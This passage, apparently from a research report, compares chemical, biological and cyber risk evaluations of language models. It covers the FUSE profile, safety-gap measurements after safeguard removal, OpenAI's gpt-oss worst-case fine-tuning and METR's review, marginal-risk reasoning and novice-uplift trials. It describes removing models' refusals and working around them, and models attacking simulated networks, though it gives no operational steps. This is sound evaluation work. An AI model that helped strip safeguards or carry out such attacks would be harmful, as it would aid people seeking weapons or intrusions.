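The stage results show that GPT-5.5 is fairly close to Mythos Preview at triggering bugs, but only Mythos Preview can regularly turn them into working attacks. Their average scores, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview, hide this difference and suggest that GPT-5.5 has most of Mythos Preview's ability. For someone worried about complete exploits, the last row matters more than the average.

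### Knowledge, defence and harm

CAISI's table covers only capability. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, built a profile that also covers safeguards. It tested 12 Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and Kimi models, released between March 2023 and August 2026, on chemistry and biology through the companies' commercial interfaces.

The profile has three parts:

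- **Knowledge** is the model's ability on 3,773 multiple-choice questions, estimated with one-parameter IRT and a guessing floor of 25%.
- **Defence** is how well the model resists requests for harmful help over 298 conversations of five rounds each. An automated judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, scores each conversation from 0 to 100, and higher is safer.
- **Harm** has two entries, based on 200 open-ended questions. One is the share of questions that get no usable answer, and the other is the severity of the answers the model does give. The same judge scores severity from 0 to 100, and higher is more dangerous.

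The researchers report severity and the unanswered share together because neither is informative alone. A model could refuse almost every question but give very detailed answers to the rest. The researchers don't add the parts together, because there is no natural way to convert a unit of IRT ability into points on the judge's scale.

| Model | Biology knowledge | Chemistry knowledge | Defence | Questions unanswered | Severity of answers |
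|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.59 | 1.21 | 96.3 | 12.0% | 72.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −0.37 | 1.11 | 99.6 | 18.0% | 78.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 1.04 | 0.83 | 95.8 | 4.5% | 70.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.82 | 0.45 | 73.3 | 10.5% | 77.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.53 | 0.37 | 71.0 | 0.5% | 76.1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | −1.22 | −1.20 | 76.2 | 3.0% | 69.3 |

Neither of the two leading open-weight models in the table is more dangerous on every measure. Kimi K3 scores higher on knowledge than DeepSeek V4 Pro and leaves fewer questions unanswered, but it resists harmful requests much better and gives less severe answers.

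To test whether the parts measure different things, Jin and colleagues calculated rank correlations, which are 1 when two measures put the models in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.557 between knowledge and defence, 0.469 between knowledge and severity, and 0.326 between defence and severity, so no part could replace another. But 12 models are too few to show how closely the parts are related. The 95% interval for defence and severity runs from −0.28 to 0.78, which includes both no relationship and a strong one. The researchers therefore describe the parts as non-redundant rather than independent.

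A smaller hacking test suggests that averages can also hide differences within one part of a profile. GPT-4o's mean defence score was 61.2, but it scored 100 on some kinds of attack and 35 on others.

### Knowledge over time

Jin and colleagues conclude that hazardous knowledge rose within every family, but they tested only one Kimi model, so the trend applies only to the other three families. In those families, each new release scored higher than the one before it when biology and chemistry scores are averaged.

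Scores in the separate subjects are less regular. Claude's biology score fell from 0.77 for Opus 4.5 to −0.37 for Opus 4.8, an exception the researchers mention. Its chemistry score also fell, from 0.56 for Opus 4 to −0.11 for Opus 4.5. Opus 4.8 may not know less biology than its predecessor. The researchers marked empty replies as wrong, so if Anthropic's filter blocked some biology questions, as commercial filters have blocked ordinary medical questions in other tests, the knowledge score would partly reflect the filter.

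The other parts did not follow one trend. Defence rose from 65.3 to 96.3 across the GPT models but only from 60.2 to 73.3 across DeepSeek's. In all three families, the latest model's answers were more severe than the earliest model's.

### What the knowledge questions measure

Most of the 3,773 questions test ordinary science, including some from China's college entrance exam. Only 304 concern a specific hazard, and only 138 of those test knowledge that would more directly enable harm. Ordinary science is reasonable to test because a novice lacks it, but a model could earn a high score almost entirely from textbook chemistry and biology.

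To check whether this matters, Jin and colleagues rescored the models on only the 304 hazard-specific questions. The new ranking had a correlation of 0.93 with the old one. GPT-5.5 lost first place to DeepSeek V4 Pro by 1.3 points, less than the standard error of 2.6. Kimi K3 fell from second to fourth.

| Questions | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,773 | 84.0% | 79.6% | 82.2% |
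| 304 hazard-specific | 78.0% | 79.3% | 75.7% |
| 138 more directly enabling | 71.7% | 78.3% | 67.4% |

DeepSeek's model does better relative to the other two as the set of questions narrows. Its lead over GPT-5.5 on the last set is 6.6 points, with a standard error of about 5.2 if the two results are treated as independent, so the lead could be chance. Filters may also have blocked some of GPT-5.5's answers to the most sensitive questions. They are a less likely explanation for Kimi K3's drop of almost 15 points between the full set and the smallest one, because that model rarely returned empty replies in the defence test.

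This check is weak for biology because 265 of the 304 hazard-specific questions are about chemistry, which leaves only 39. If a model answers three-quarters of those 39 correctly, its score has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so the check can't distinguish models with similar biological knowledge.

### The automated judge and the experts

The defence and harm scores depend on the judge, so three specialists in chemical and biological safety checked it by scoring 50 conversations and 50 answers without seeing the model's name or the judge's score. The specialists agreed closely with one another, with an intraclass correlation of 0.91 for defence and 0.85 for harm, where 1 means identical scores.

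The judge ranked the items in a similar order to the experts, with rank correlations of 0.78 for defence and 0.63 for harm, but its scores averaged 23.8 points higher for defence and 18.4 points higher for harm. Defence scores that are too high make models look safer, while harm scores that are too high make their answers look more dangerous.

The errors also vary with the content:

| Experts' majority verdict | Judge's typical excess, defence | Judge's typical excess, harm |
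|---|---|---|
| Safe | 3.5 | 31.7 |
| Borderline | 33.2 | 25.5 |
| Unsafe | 46.0 | 2.3 |

The judge overrated defence most in the conversations that the experts considered unsafe. The scores of models with weak defences are therefore probably the most inflated, and the true gap between DeepSeek's models and those with the strongest defences may be wider than the table shows.

When scoring harm, the judge overrated safe answers the most. This matters because many of the 200 questions are close to ordinary laboratory work. Eighty-four come from a laboratory safety benchmark, 66 from a test about correcting experimental protocols, and only 50 from WMDP, the public set of proxy questions on weapons-related knowledge. A complete, practical answer to a harmless question may have received a high severity score.

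Differences in severity between models are also small. All 12 averages lie between 69.3 and 78.0, and the range shrinks to less than 5 points when Jin and colleagues convert the scores to the experts' scale. The judge scored answers from GPT models 7.9 points higher than five other automated judges did on average, but answers from the other families only 1.4 to 2.6 points higher. That bias is large enough to change the GPT models' severity ranking. The defence ranking is more dependable, since the other judges put the 12 models in almost the same order.

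Jin and colleagues therefore use the judge only to rank models, not to measure absolute risk. This is reasonable for defence, because the severity scores are too close together and too dependent on the choice of judge to support more than a rough order.

### Replies that never arrive

Three Claude models returned empty replies in 68–79% of conversation turns, with no error message. Jin and colleagues infer that a filter on the company's servers removed the text. They gave each empty reply nearly full marks for defence, because the user received nothing harmful.

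Counting conversations with no visible reply affects some of the study's main comparisons. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3 have almost the same average knowledge, but their defence scores are 89.9 and 60.2, a gap of nearly 30 points. Counting only conversations with at least one visible reply lowers Opus 4's score to 72.8 and reduces the gap by more than half, to less than 13 points.

Opus 4.8 still scores 98.3 by that measure, so it also resists well when its replies are visible. But the conversations that got through the filter may have been the milder ones. Under the extreme assumption that every fully silent conversation scores zero, its result would fall to 23.7, so the test reveals little about the model behind the filter.

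Empty replies have an even larger effect on expected harm, the study's combined measure, which multiplies the severity of a model's answers by the share of questions it answers. Opus 4.8 has the third-lowest expected harm of the 12 models, at 63.9. Its figure would rise to 77.2, the highest of the 12, if only written refusals counted as refusals and the missing answers were as severe as the visible ones.

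Expected harm can also give quite different models similar scores. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 69.6 by answering every question, though its answers were relatively mild. DeepSeek V4 Pro left a tenth of the questions unanswered but scored 69.0 because its other answers were more severe.

### Does the profile show which model is riskier?

Jin and colleagues present the profile as a way to help regulators, who cannot tell which model poses greater risk. The profile is clearly better than a knowledge score or a refusal rate alone. But unless its entries are weighted, it can rank two models only when one is at least as dangerous as the other on every entry, which is rare.

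The 12 models make 66 pairs, but only three pairs have one model that is more dangerous than the other on all five entries in the profile table above. DeepSeek-V3 and V4 Flash are each more dangerous than Claude 3 Haiku, and V4 Pro is more dangerous than Claude Opus 4.5. The last result depends on a difference of 0.05 units in biology knowledge, which is less than half of either model's standard error. Averaging biology and chemistry into one knowledge score raises the number of such pairs to eight, but the average doesn't show which subject a model knows.

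For the other pairs, a regulator has to decide how much resistance to harmful requests makes up for greater knowledge. That depends on who might misuse the model. Jin and colleagues assume someone who uses a company's interface and has general scientific literacy but no specialist training or laboratory. For that person, a good filter may matter most. A trained chemist may need little help with ordinary science, so the most specific questions would deserve more weight.

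This threat model does not cover someone who runs an open-weight model privately. DeepSeek V4 Pro left 10.5% of the harm questions unanswered, refusing 2.5% in text and returning empty replies to the other 8%. If a filter on DeepSeek's servers removed the text of those replies, a person running the weights would not encounter that filter. If the empty replies were technical failures, the interface made the model look slightly more cautious than it is.

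Kimi K3 almost always refused in visible text, which suggests that its defences are part of the model, although a server can also send a written refusal. Even built-in defences may not last, because, as UK AISI points out, users can remove them from downloaded weights. Jin and colleagues may also have tested a different version of V4 Pro from the one CAISI tested. They date theirs to 13 August 2026, three months after CAISI published its evaluation of a model with the same name.

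The same defence score therefore means something different for open and closed models. The public can use Claude only through services that have the provider's safeguards, so a test of such a service shows what people can get. For DeepSeek and Kimi, a test of one service covers only one way of using the model, and a person planning harm can choose another. The knowledge scores are the entries in the profile most likely to apply to both open and closed models.

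## The model as released and the model after modification

Nearly all the scores compared so far are for models as their developers released them. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can modify it, so the same model can have at least three sets of scores.

As released, the model keeps the refusals it learned in training. Removing its safeguards makes it answer requests it would have refused but teaches it nothing new. Further training in a dangerous domain may also add knowledge or skill. An evaluator who wants to know what an ordinary user will get should test the released version. The two modified versions are better guides to what a determined attacker could get. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that many users lack the skill or motive to remove safeguards, but one person who has both can share the modified copy with everyone else.

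### The safety gap

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters, before and after removing their safeguards. They call the difference the safety gap.

The most direct test would ask dangerous questions and check the answers against an expert's. The researchers knew of no such test, and publishing one could itself be dangerous. They instead multiplied two rates that are safer to measure:

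effective dangerous capability = share of dangerous questions answered × accuracy on related harmless questions

For the first rate, the researchers used a language model to help write 1,111 questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and an automated judge to classify each reply as complying or refusing. The second rate is accuracy on WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice proxy questions. They took the option to which the model assigned the highest probability as its answer, so a refusal could not lower its accuracy.

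Suppose a model answers 10% of the dangerous questions and gets 70% of the harmless ones right. Its score is 0.10 × 0.70 = 0.07. With its safeguards removed, it answers 95% of the dangerous questions, but its accuracy on the harmless ones stays at 70%, so its score is 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.665. The safety gap is 0.665 − 0.07 = 0.595, which comes entirely from the higher answer rate.

The real results followed this pattern. Llama 3.1 405B answered 3% of the biology questions as released and 80% after modification, while its accuracy stayed at 85%. The table shows the product of these two rates for biology, calculated from the study's results for one of its methods of removing safeguards. Each figure is rounded separately.

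| Model | As released | Without safeguards | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.38 | 0.23 | −0.15 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.18 | 0.77 | 0.60 |

Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the gap widens as models get larger. This is true overall in both families, though Llama 3.1 70B is an exception because it already answered 39% of the biology questions as released.

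A narrow gap doesn't mean that a model is safe. Qwen 2.5 1.5B has a gap of only 0.03 because it refused little before modification. In the Qwen family, the gap widens with model size partly because larger models refuse more as released and partly because they have greater knowledge. The smallest Qwen model has a negative gap because the modification made it less accurate and less likely to answer.

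### When the order changes

As released, Qwen 2.5 1.5B scores about 20 times as high for dangerous capability as Llama 3.1 405B, a model 270 times its size. Without safeguards, the Llama model scores higher, 0.68 to 0.53, so comparing only the released versions would misidentify the more dangerous model.

The order can also change between models of similar size. Llama 3.1 70B scores higher than Qwen 2.5 72B as released (0.32 to 0.18) but lower without safeguards (0.66 to 0.77). The two models are nearly equally accurate on the questions they answer, so the reversal comes almost entirely from how often they answer. The modified Qwen model answered 92% of the biology questions and the modified Llama model 81%, a difference of about four standard errors.

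However, when the researchers removed safeguards with another method, both models scored 0.82. An attacker could try several methods and keep the best result, so the tie is probably the better guide to what each model makes possible. An evaluator who tries only one method may be measuring how well that method suits each family.

The ranking of the models as released also reversed with a later Llama release. Llama 3.3 70B answered fewer of the dangerous questions and scored 0.15, slightly below the Qwen model. A claim that "Llama is more dangerous than Qwen" therefore needs to specify which releases are being compared and whether the models have been modified.

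The researchers acknowledge that they tested only two families, neither of which had safeguards designed to withstand tampering. They also note that their measure may be too high if models are worse at answering dangerous questions than harmless ones.

Multiplying the two rates would also give a score of about 0.25 to a model that knows nothing but answers every question by guessing. The product does not measure damage to the quality of a model's written answers either. After the modification used for the table, Llama 3.1 8B's quality score on harmless trivia questions fell from 93% to 70%, while the other method left it almost unchanged.

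### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

OpenAI trained its own open-weight model to become more capable in dangerous fields before releasing it in August 2025, which Dombrowski and colleagues did not do with the models in their study. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), later accepted at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, describes the results.

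The researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They made one version of gpt-oss-120b for biology and another for cybersecurity to test whether these would reach "High" capability under OpenAI's risk framework. They have not released either version. In biology, a High model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

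There were four main biology tests. Tacit Knowledge has multiple-choice questions about practical knowledge that is hard to find in print. Gryphon Free Response requires long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. In ProtocolQA, the model has to find errors in published laboratory procedures, and in TroubleshootingBench it does the same with 52 procedures that are not available online.

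Paper Notes' unofficial summary of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* lists scores for these tests. The figures are second-hand, but they fit the paper's description of how gpt-oss compares with the other open-weight models. OpenAI calculated the expert baselines in different ways for different tests.

| Model and state | Tacit Knowledge | Gryphon Free Response | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench |
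|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, as released | 68.0 | 0.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
| gpt-oss, without safeguards | 67.0 | 62.5 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| The same, with web browsing | 75.4 | 66.9 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
| The same, with biology training | 75.7 | 71.5 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 68.7 | 74.4 | 23.8 | 18.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 74.6 | 66.6 | 15.4 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3 Thinking | 67.8 | 76.8 | 22.1 | 16.7 |
| o3 (closed), without safeguards, with browsing | 76.9 | 72.0 | 39.2 | 32.2 |
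| Expert baseline | 80 | about 20 | 54 | 36.4 |

Removing the safeguards made a large difference only on Gryphon Free Response, where the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. The other tests use mostly harmless questions, so the released model refused few of them.

On Tacit Knowledge, nearly all of the later improvement came from web browsing, which raised the score by 8.4 points, while the biology training added only 0.3. On ProtocolQA, browsing and training contributed about equally, but gpt-oss still scored far below the experts.

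The specially trained model scored below OpenAI's closed model o3 on every test except possibly Tacit Knowledge. OpenAI had previously judged o3 to be below High. On Tacit Knowledge, Wallace and colleagues put the specially trained model one point ahead of o3, a difference too small to matter much, whereas OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) puts o3 ahead.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, worked with OpenAI on four more tests. On average, the specially trained gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for this comparison.

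### Why cyber training added little

In cybersecurity, gpt-oss scored almost the same in all three states. The released model never refused the cyber tasks, so removing its safeguards had no effect. Further training on 264 hacking puzzles raised its score on professional-level puzzles slightly, but the gain was within the margin of error. The score remained 3 percentage points below o3's.

The researchers also tested the models on five simulated networks, four of them easy. No model completed any of the five without hints. Most failures on the cyber tasks came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly, misusing tools or abandoning a promising approach too early. Training on puzzles did little to correct these weaknesses.

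More attempts would help, but Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. A well-funded attacker might be able to make that many attempts while searching public code for flaws, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

The study supports the claim that gpt-oss was weaker than o3 at cyber tasks. It provides much less evidence about other open-weight models, because the researchers compared gpt-oss only with o3 on those tasks.

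### Was the biology comparison fair?

The researchers prepared the other open-weight models much less. They did not train these models for biology or remove their safeguards through training, and did not give them web browsing in the four main tests. They did find ways around the models' refusals on Gryphon Free Response.

Whether this unequal treatment is unfair depends on the conclusion drawn from it. It is cautious for OpenAI's question, which was whether gpt-oss would greatly raise the level of biological capability available in open-weight models. If Qwen3 Thinking can match the specially trained gpt-oss without special training, it would presumably do at least as well with some. Wallace and colleagues similarly argue that most differences in set-up favoured gpt-oss.

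The comparison cannot show which family would be strongest after equal preparation. The specially trained gpt-oss leads Kimi K2 by 1.1 points on Tacit Knowledge, but web browsing alone raised gpt-oss's score by 8.4 points. With the same gain from browsing, Kimi K2 would score 83, ahead of gpt-oss, o3 and the expert baseline. Nobody tested this, and Kimi K2 might be worse than gpt-oss at using a browser.

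The lead on TroubleshootingBench is more convincing. As released, gpt-oss already scored 4.6 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528, the best of the other open-weight models on that test. All the extra preparation added only 2.7 points, so it probably does not explain the final lead of 7.3 points on its own. On this skill, gpt-oss does seem to have added to what open-weight models could already do.

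The unequal preparation also makes the older models look less dangerous than they were. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they underestimated these models' worst-case capabilities. As a result, the increase in capability from the older models to gpt-oss looks larger than it was.

Putting the same effort into modifying each family would make the test fairer, but OpenAI said it lacked the capacity to do this for every model.

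### METR's review

OpenAI asked outside experts, including the research organisation METR, to review its methods rather than repeat the training, which would have taken considerable resources.

METR could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 working days, and it did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI reviewed its account before publication. METR removed one reference to an unpublished draft at OpenAI's request, but says its conclusions did not change.

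METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, because it was the only one of the four biology tests OpenAI was using at the time on which o3 had not passed the expert baseline. A mistake in that test could therefore have changed the judgement about whether a model was High.

In response to the review, OpenAI corrected an earlier version of ProtocolQA that had overestimated the models' performance, and ran all the models again. OpenAI also added training material closer to the skill that ProtocolQA tests.

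METR says OpenAI carried out eight of the 17 recommendations, including five of the six urgent ones, while OpenAI says it carried out nine. OpenAI says it acted on 11 of the 22 recommendations from all its outside reviewers, including nine of the 12 urgent ones. For example, it declined to use a stronger scaffold on every test because it expected little benefit. It also rejected a suggestion to drop ProtocolQA, arguing that the test measured something the others did not.

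The main disagreement was about what counts as High. METR asked for clear criteria, such as which expert baselines a model would have to exceed. OpenAI first replied that it makes a broad judgement based on test results, possible threats, safeguards and other evidence. When METR raised the issue again, OpenAI said it had fixed internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not disclose them or say how it chose them. Outsiders can therefore see that gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests, but not how close either model was to those thresholds.

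### From "little better" to "little added risk"

OpenAI decided to release gpt-oss partly because it judged the marginal risk to be small. People could already download DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and on most biology tests gpt-oss was little better than at least one of them. Someone planning harm, it reasoned, would therefore gain little by switching to gpt-oss.

The argument is reasonable for a single release if test scores capture the important differences between models, but they may not. Wallace and colleagues mention that their scores left out how easily people can run or modify a model and how often it makes things up. The weights of gpt-oss-120b fit on one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, whereas GLM-5.2 needs several chips. A model that is no more capable than its predecessors could still add risk if many more people can run it.

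The argument has a larger problem when developers use it repeatedly. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 40 on a biology test, and experts have agreed that a score of 60 would mean serious help for a novice. Seven developers then release models one after another, and each model scores three points more than the previous best:

| Release | Previous best | New score | Increase over previous best | Increase since the start |
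|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 43 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 43 | 46 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 46 | 49 | 3 | 9 |
| 4 | 49 | 52 | 3 | 12 |
| 5 | 52 | 55 | 3 | 15 |
| 6 | 55 | 58 | 3 | 18 |
| 7 | 58 | 61 | 3 | 21 |

Every developer can truthfully report that its model is only slightly better than what people can already download. If the standard error of each comparison is three points, the same size as each increase, none of the increases is statistically significant. But together, the seven releases have raised the best score by 21 points, past the agreed limit.

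The baseline moved in a similar way during OpenAI's study. At first, OpenAI compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out partway through, and OpenAI concluded that they were capable enough that gpt-oss would not significantly raise the level already available from open-weight models. Including them was reasonable because nobody could withdraw them. But once gpt-oss was out, the next developer could use it as a baseline in the same way.

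Someone defending the marginal-risk argument could reply that stopping the seventh release would not undo the first six, so attackers would still have a model that scores 58. This is a good reason to use the comparison when estimating the effect of one release, but it doesn't show whether the total risk is acceptable or whether the next small step will cross the limit.

For this reason, Wallace and colleagues say that developers should consider absolute as well as marginal risk. With a limit of 60, the sixth and seventh releases would get different treatment even though each adds three points. The limit would have to apply to the model after modification, because the released version of a dangerous model could easily pass by refusing to answer, as gpt-oss did on Gryphon Free Response. Developers would also need to set the limit before seeing the results, and unless they published it, outsiders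 couldn't check whether they had kept to it.

### What is missing for 2026 models

Both studies used models available by August 2025. A brief search found no comparable 2026 study that measured several open-weight families in all three states. Casper and colleagues say research on safety tools for open-weight models is limited.

The 2026 government comparisons left the open-weight models' learned refusals in place. That probably matters more for biology, where refusals can hide most of a model's knowledge, than for exploit development, which GLM-5.2 never refused.

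The effect of further cyber training is harder to guess. Such training did little for gpt-oss, which was poor at long tasks in general. Newer open-weight models are much better at long tasks, so specialised training might now help more. But developers may already have done much of that training, as Z.ai did when it trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities.

Leaving dangerous material out of a model's training data might be a more lasting safeguard than teaching it to refuse, but OpenAI's results are not encouraging. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of biology in several of gpt-oss's training datasets. With refusals removed from both models, gpt-oss still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without that reduction. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3.1 Pro without cyber-related data, but the model's reported score doesn't show how it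 would perform after someone else trained it further.

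## From benchmark scores to real-world risk

Even a perfect measurement of what a modified model can do would leave most of the risk unmeasured. For a model to contribute to harm, someone has to obtain it, decide to attack and keep trying. The model has to improve that person's chance of success, the victim's defences have to fail, and the attack has to do damage. A benchmark score is evidence only about whether the model improves the attacker's chance of success.

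### Multiplying the links

A simple way to combine the links is to multiply them:

expected yearly harm = people who try × attempts per person × chance that an attempt works × chance that defences fail × damage per success

Suppose 20 people use a model to attack small companies, and each makes five attempts a year. The technical steps work 10% of the time, defences miss one in five of the working attacks, and each success costs the victim $50,000. The 100 attempts produce ten working attacks, two of which get past the defences, so the expected harm is $100,000 a year.

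Suppose a new model doubles the benchmark score from 30% to 60%. If the benchmark tests exploit writing but most attempts fail earlier because the attackers can't get into the network, the share of attempts that work might rise only from 10% to 12%, and harm would rise by a fifth. If an attack instead has three independent steps, each as hard as a typical benchmark task, the chance of completing all three rises from 2.7% to 21.6%, and harm rises eightfold.

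To find the harm the model adds, an evaluator also has to subtract the harm the same people would have caused without it. If 9% of their attempts would have worked with older tools, $90,000 of the original $100,000 in harm would have happened anyway.

Two models with the same score can also carry very different risks. In this invented example, all three models are equally capable:

| Factor | Closed model | Open-weight, runs on a laptop | Open-weight, needs a costly server |
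|---|---|---|---|
| People who try | 20 | 20 | 4 |
| Attempts per person | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Attempts that get past the provider's filters | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| Chance that an attempt works | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that defences fail | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Damage per success | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Expected yearly harm | $10,000 | $100,000 | $20,000 |

The last column may be too optimistic, because attackers can rent servers or use a copy that someone else hosts.

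### What success and failure show

Success on a realistic task shows that a model can do that task under the test conditions. Kimi K3 completed the cyber range "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that the model can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

The conditions in that conclusion matter because real networks may not meet them. A real network may have no usable route from the first machine to the valuable data, whereas the range has a planted one. The range also has no active defenders, so the model can take its time, and no penalty for alerts, so it can use noisy methods such as guessing thousands of passwords. On a defended network, those methods could alert the defenders and end the attack.

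Alerts, which the range lacks, could lower a model's success rate. Suppose each of the 32 steps had a 5% chance of setting off an alert that stopped the attack. A model that completes the undefended range 10% of the time would then complete it about 1.9% of the time. With a 1% chance of an alert per step, it would succeed about 7% of the time. The range results give no basis for choosing between these figures, because the range does not measure how often a model's actions would set off alerts.

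In other ways, the range is harder than a real attack. A criminal can help the model when it gets stuck, use more than the test's 100 million tokens, or move on to an easier victim. Even with a success rate of 1.9%, an attacker who tried 100 similar companies would have about an 85% chance of breaking into at least one, if the attempts were independent.

Failure is harder to interpret, because a model can fail for reasons that would not stop an attacker. The evaluator may have used a poor scaffold or too small a token budget, or the model may have refused. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 30% chance that a model can carry out a certain attack, and suppose a model without the ability would always fail the test. A failure lowers the estimate to about 4% if the elicitation is good enough that a capable model would pass 90% of the time, but only to about 20% if a capable model would pass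 40% of the time.

The test also has to be easier than the real attack. A model that can't finish an undefended range, despite serious efforts to bring out its best performance, probably can't finish a similar network with defenders. But failure on a task harder than most real attacks is little evidence that the model would fail at easier ones. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 of "The Last Ones" on average, but UK AISI did no special elicitation for it, so the result is weak evidence that an attacker using it would get stuck there too.

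When a model scores highly on dangerous-capability tests, its developer may be unable to rule out a real danger. Zhang reports that, after extensive evaluations in February 2026, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction.

### A trial in a biology laboratory

The most direct way to check whether test scores predict real help is to compare people given a model with people who don't have it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory.

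The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received objectives but no protocols, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from.

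The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus used to carry genes into cells. Four people in the AI group completed all three (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

The AI group did better on some other measures. In cell culture, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They also finished about six days earlier on average. More of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

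Because so few people finished, the researchers combined the results from all the tasks in a statistical model after the trial. They estimated that AI assistance multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If a novice with only the internet had a 20% chance of completing a task, a novice with AI would have an estimated chance of about 28%, with an interval from 15% to 52%. The trial therefore makes a very large average effect unlikely, but it doesn't show whether AI assistance has no effect or more than doubles the chance of success.

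The trial had low statistical power, so it could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. At the completion rate they observed in the internet group, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

### Why good answers did not become good laboratory work

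The participants had access to some of the strongest models of mid-2025, with the companies' safety filters switched off. METR (2026) reports that one of these models, OpenAI's o3, had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Someone who knew only that score might have expected a much larger effect.

Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know what to ask, or may not notice when an answer is wrong. The models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task, and the AI group requested the right materials no more often than the internet group. Participants who used the models more did not do better at cell culture. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because laboratory technique is easier to learn by watching than by reading.

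A study of computer-based tasks found a much larger effect. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet across eight sets of biosecurity-related tasks. The study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), had two small groups. Ten people without science backgrounds did the written and multiple-choice tasks, and 47 with science backgrounds did the programming tasks. Many answers from ten people are weaker evidence about novices in general than the same number of answers from hundreds of people.

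Much of the difference between the two studies' results may arise because a novice can copy a correct answer from a model but can't acquire manual skill that way. But the studies also used different people and tasks, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of laboratory work. Earlier planning studies with older models found little or no effect. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes an OpenAI evaluation with 100 participants and an exercise by the research organisation RAND, neither of which found a statistically significant benefit from AI.

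The laboratory trial does not measure the chance that a novice could make a weapon. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and the participants did not combine the tasks into a complete project. But an attacker might have more than eight weeks, some training, or a newer model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

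Every model in the trial was closed, so the result may not apply to DeepSeek or Kimi. A newer trial did involve an open-weight model. The AI developer Reflection tested whether its Beam model helped novices more than Kimi K3 did in planning how to reconstruct a virus that could serve as a weapon. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a scoring guide with 14 elements that a workable plan should contain. Comparing Beam with Kimi K3 measures marginal risk directly, because Kimi K3 was already available. However, the trial was small, its results were not statistically significant, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory, so it can't show that the two models give equal help.

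Even a precise trial needs a standard for how much help is too much. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) defines material uplift as the increase in an attacker's capability over what other public tools make possible. It limits the definition to scenarios with at least 100 casualties and considers how reliably users would succeed. The added risk also depends on the starting probability. Multiplying a one-in-a-million chance by 1.42 adds far less risk than multiplying a 10% chance by the same factor.

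### Evidence from actual use

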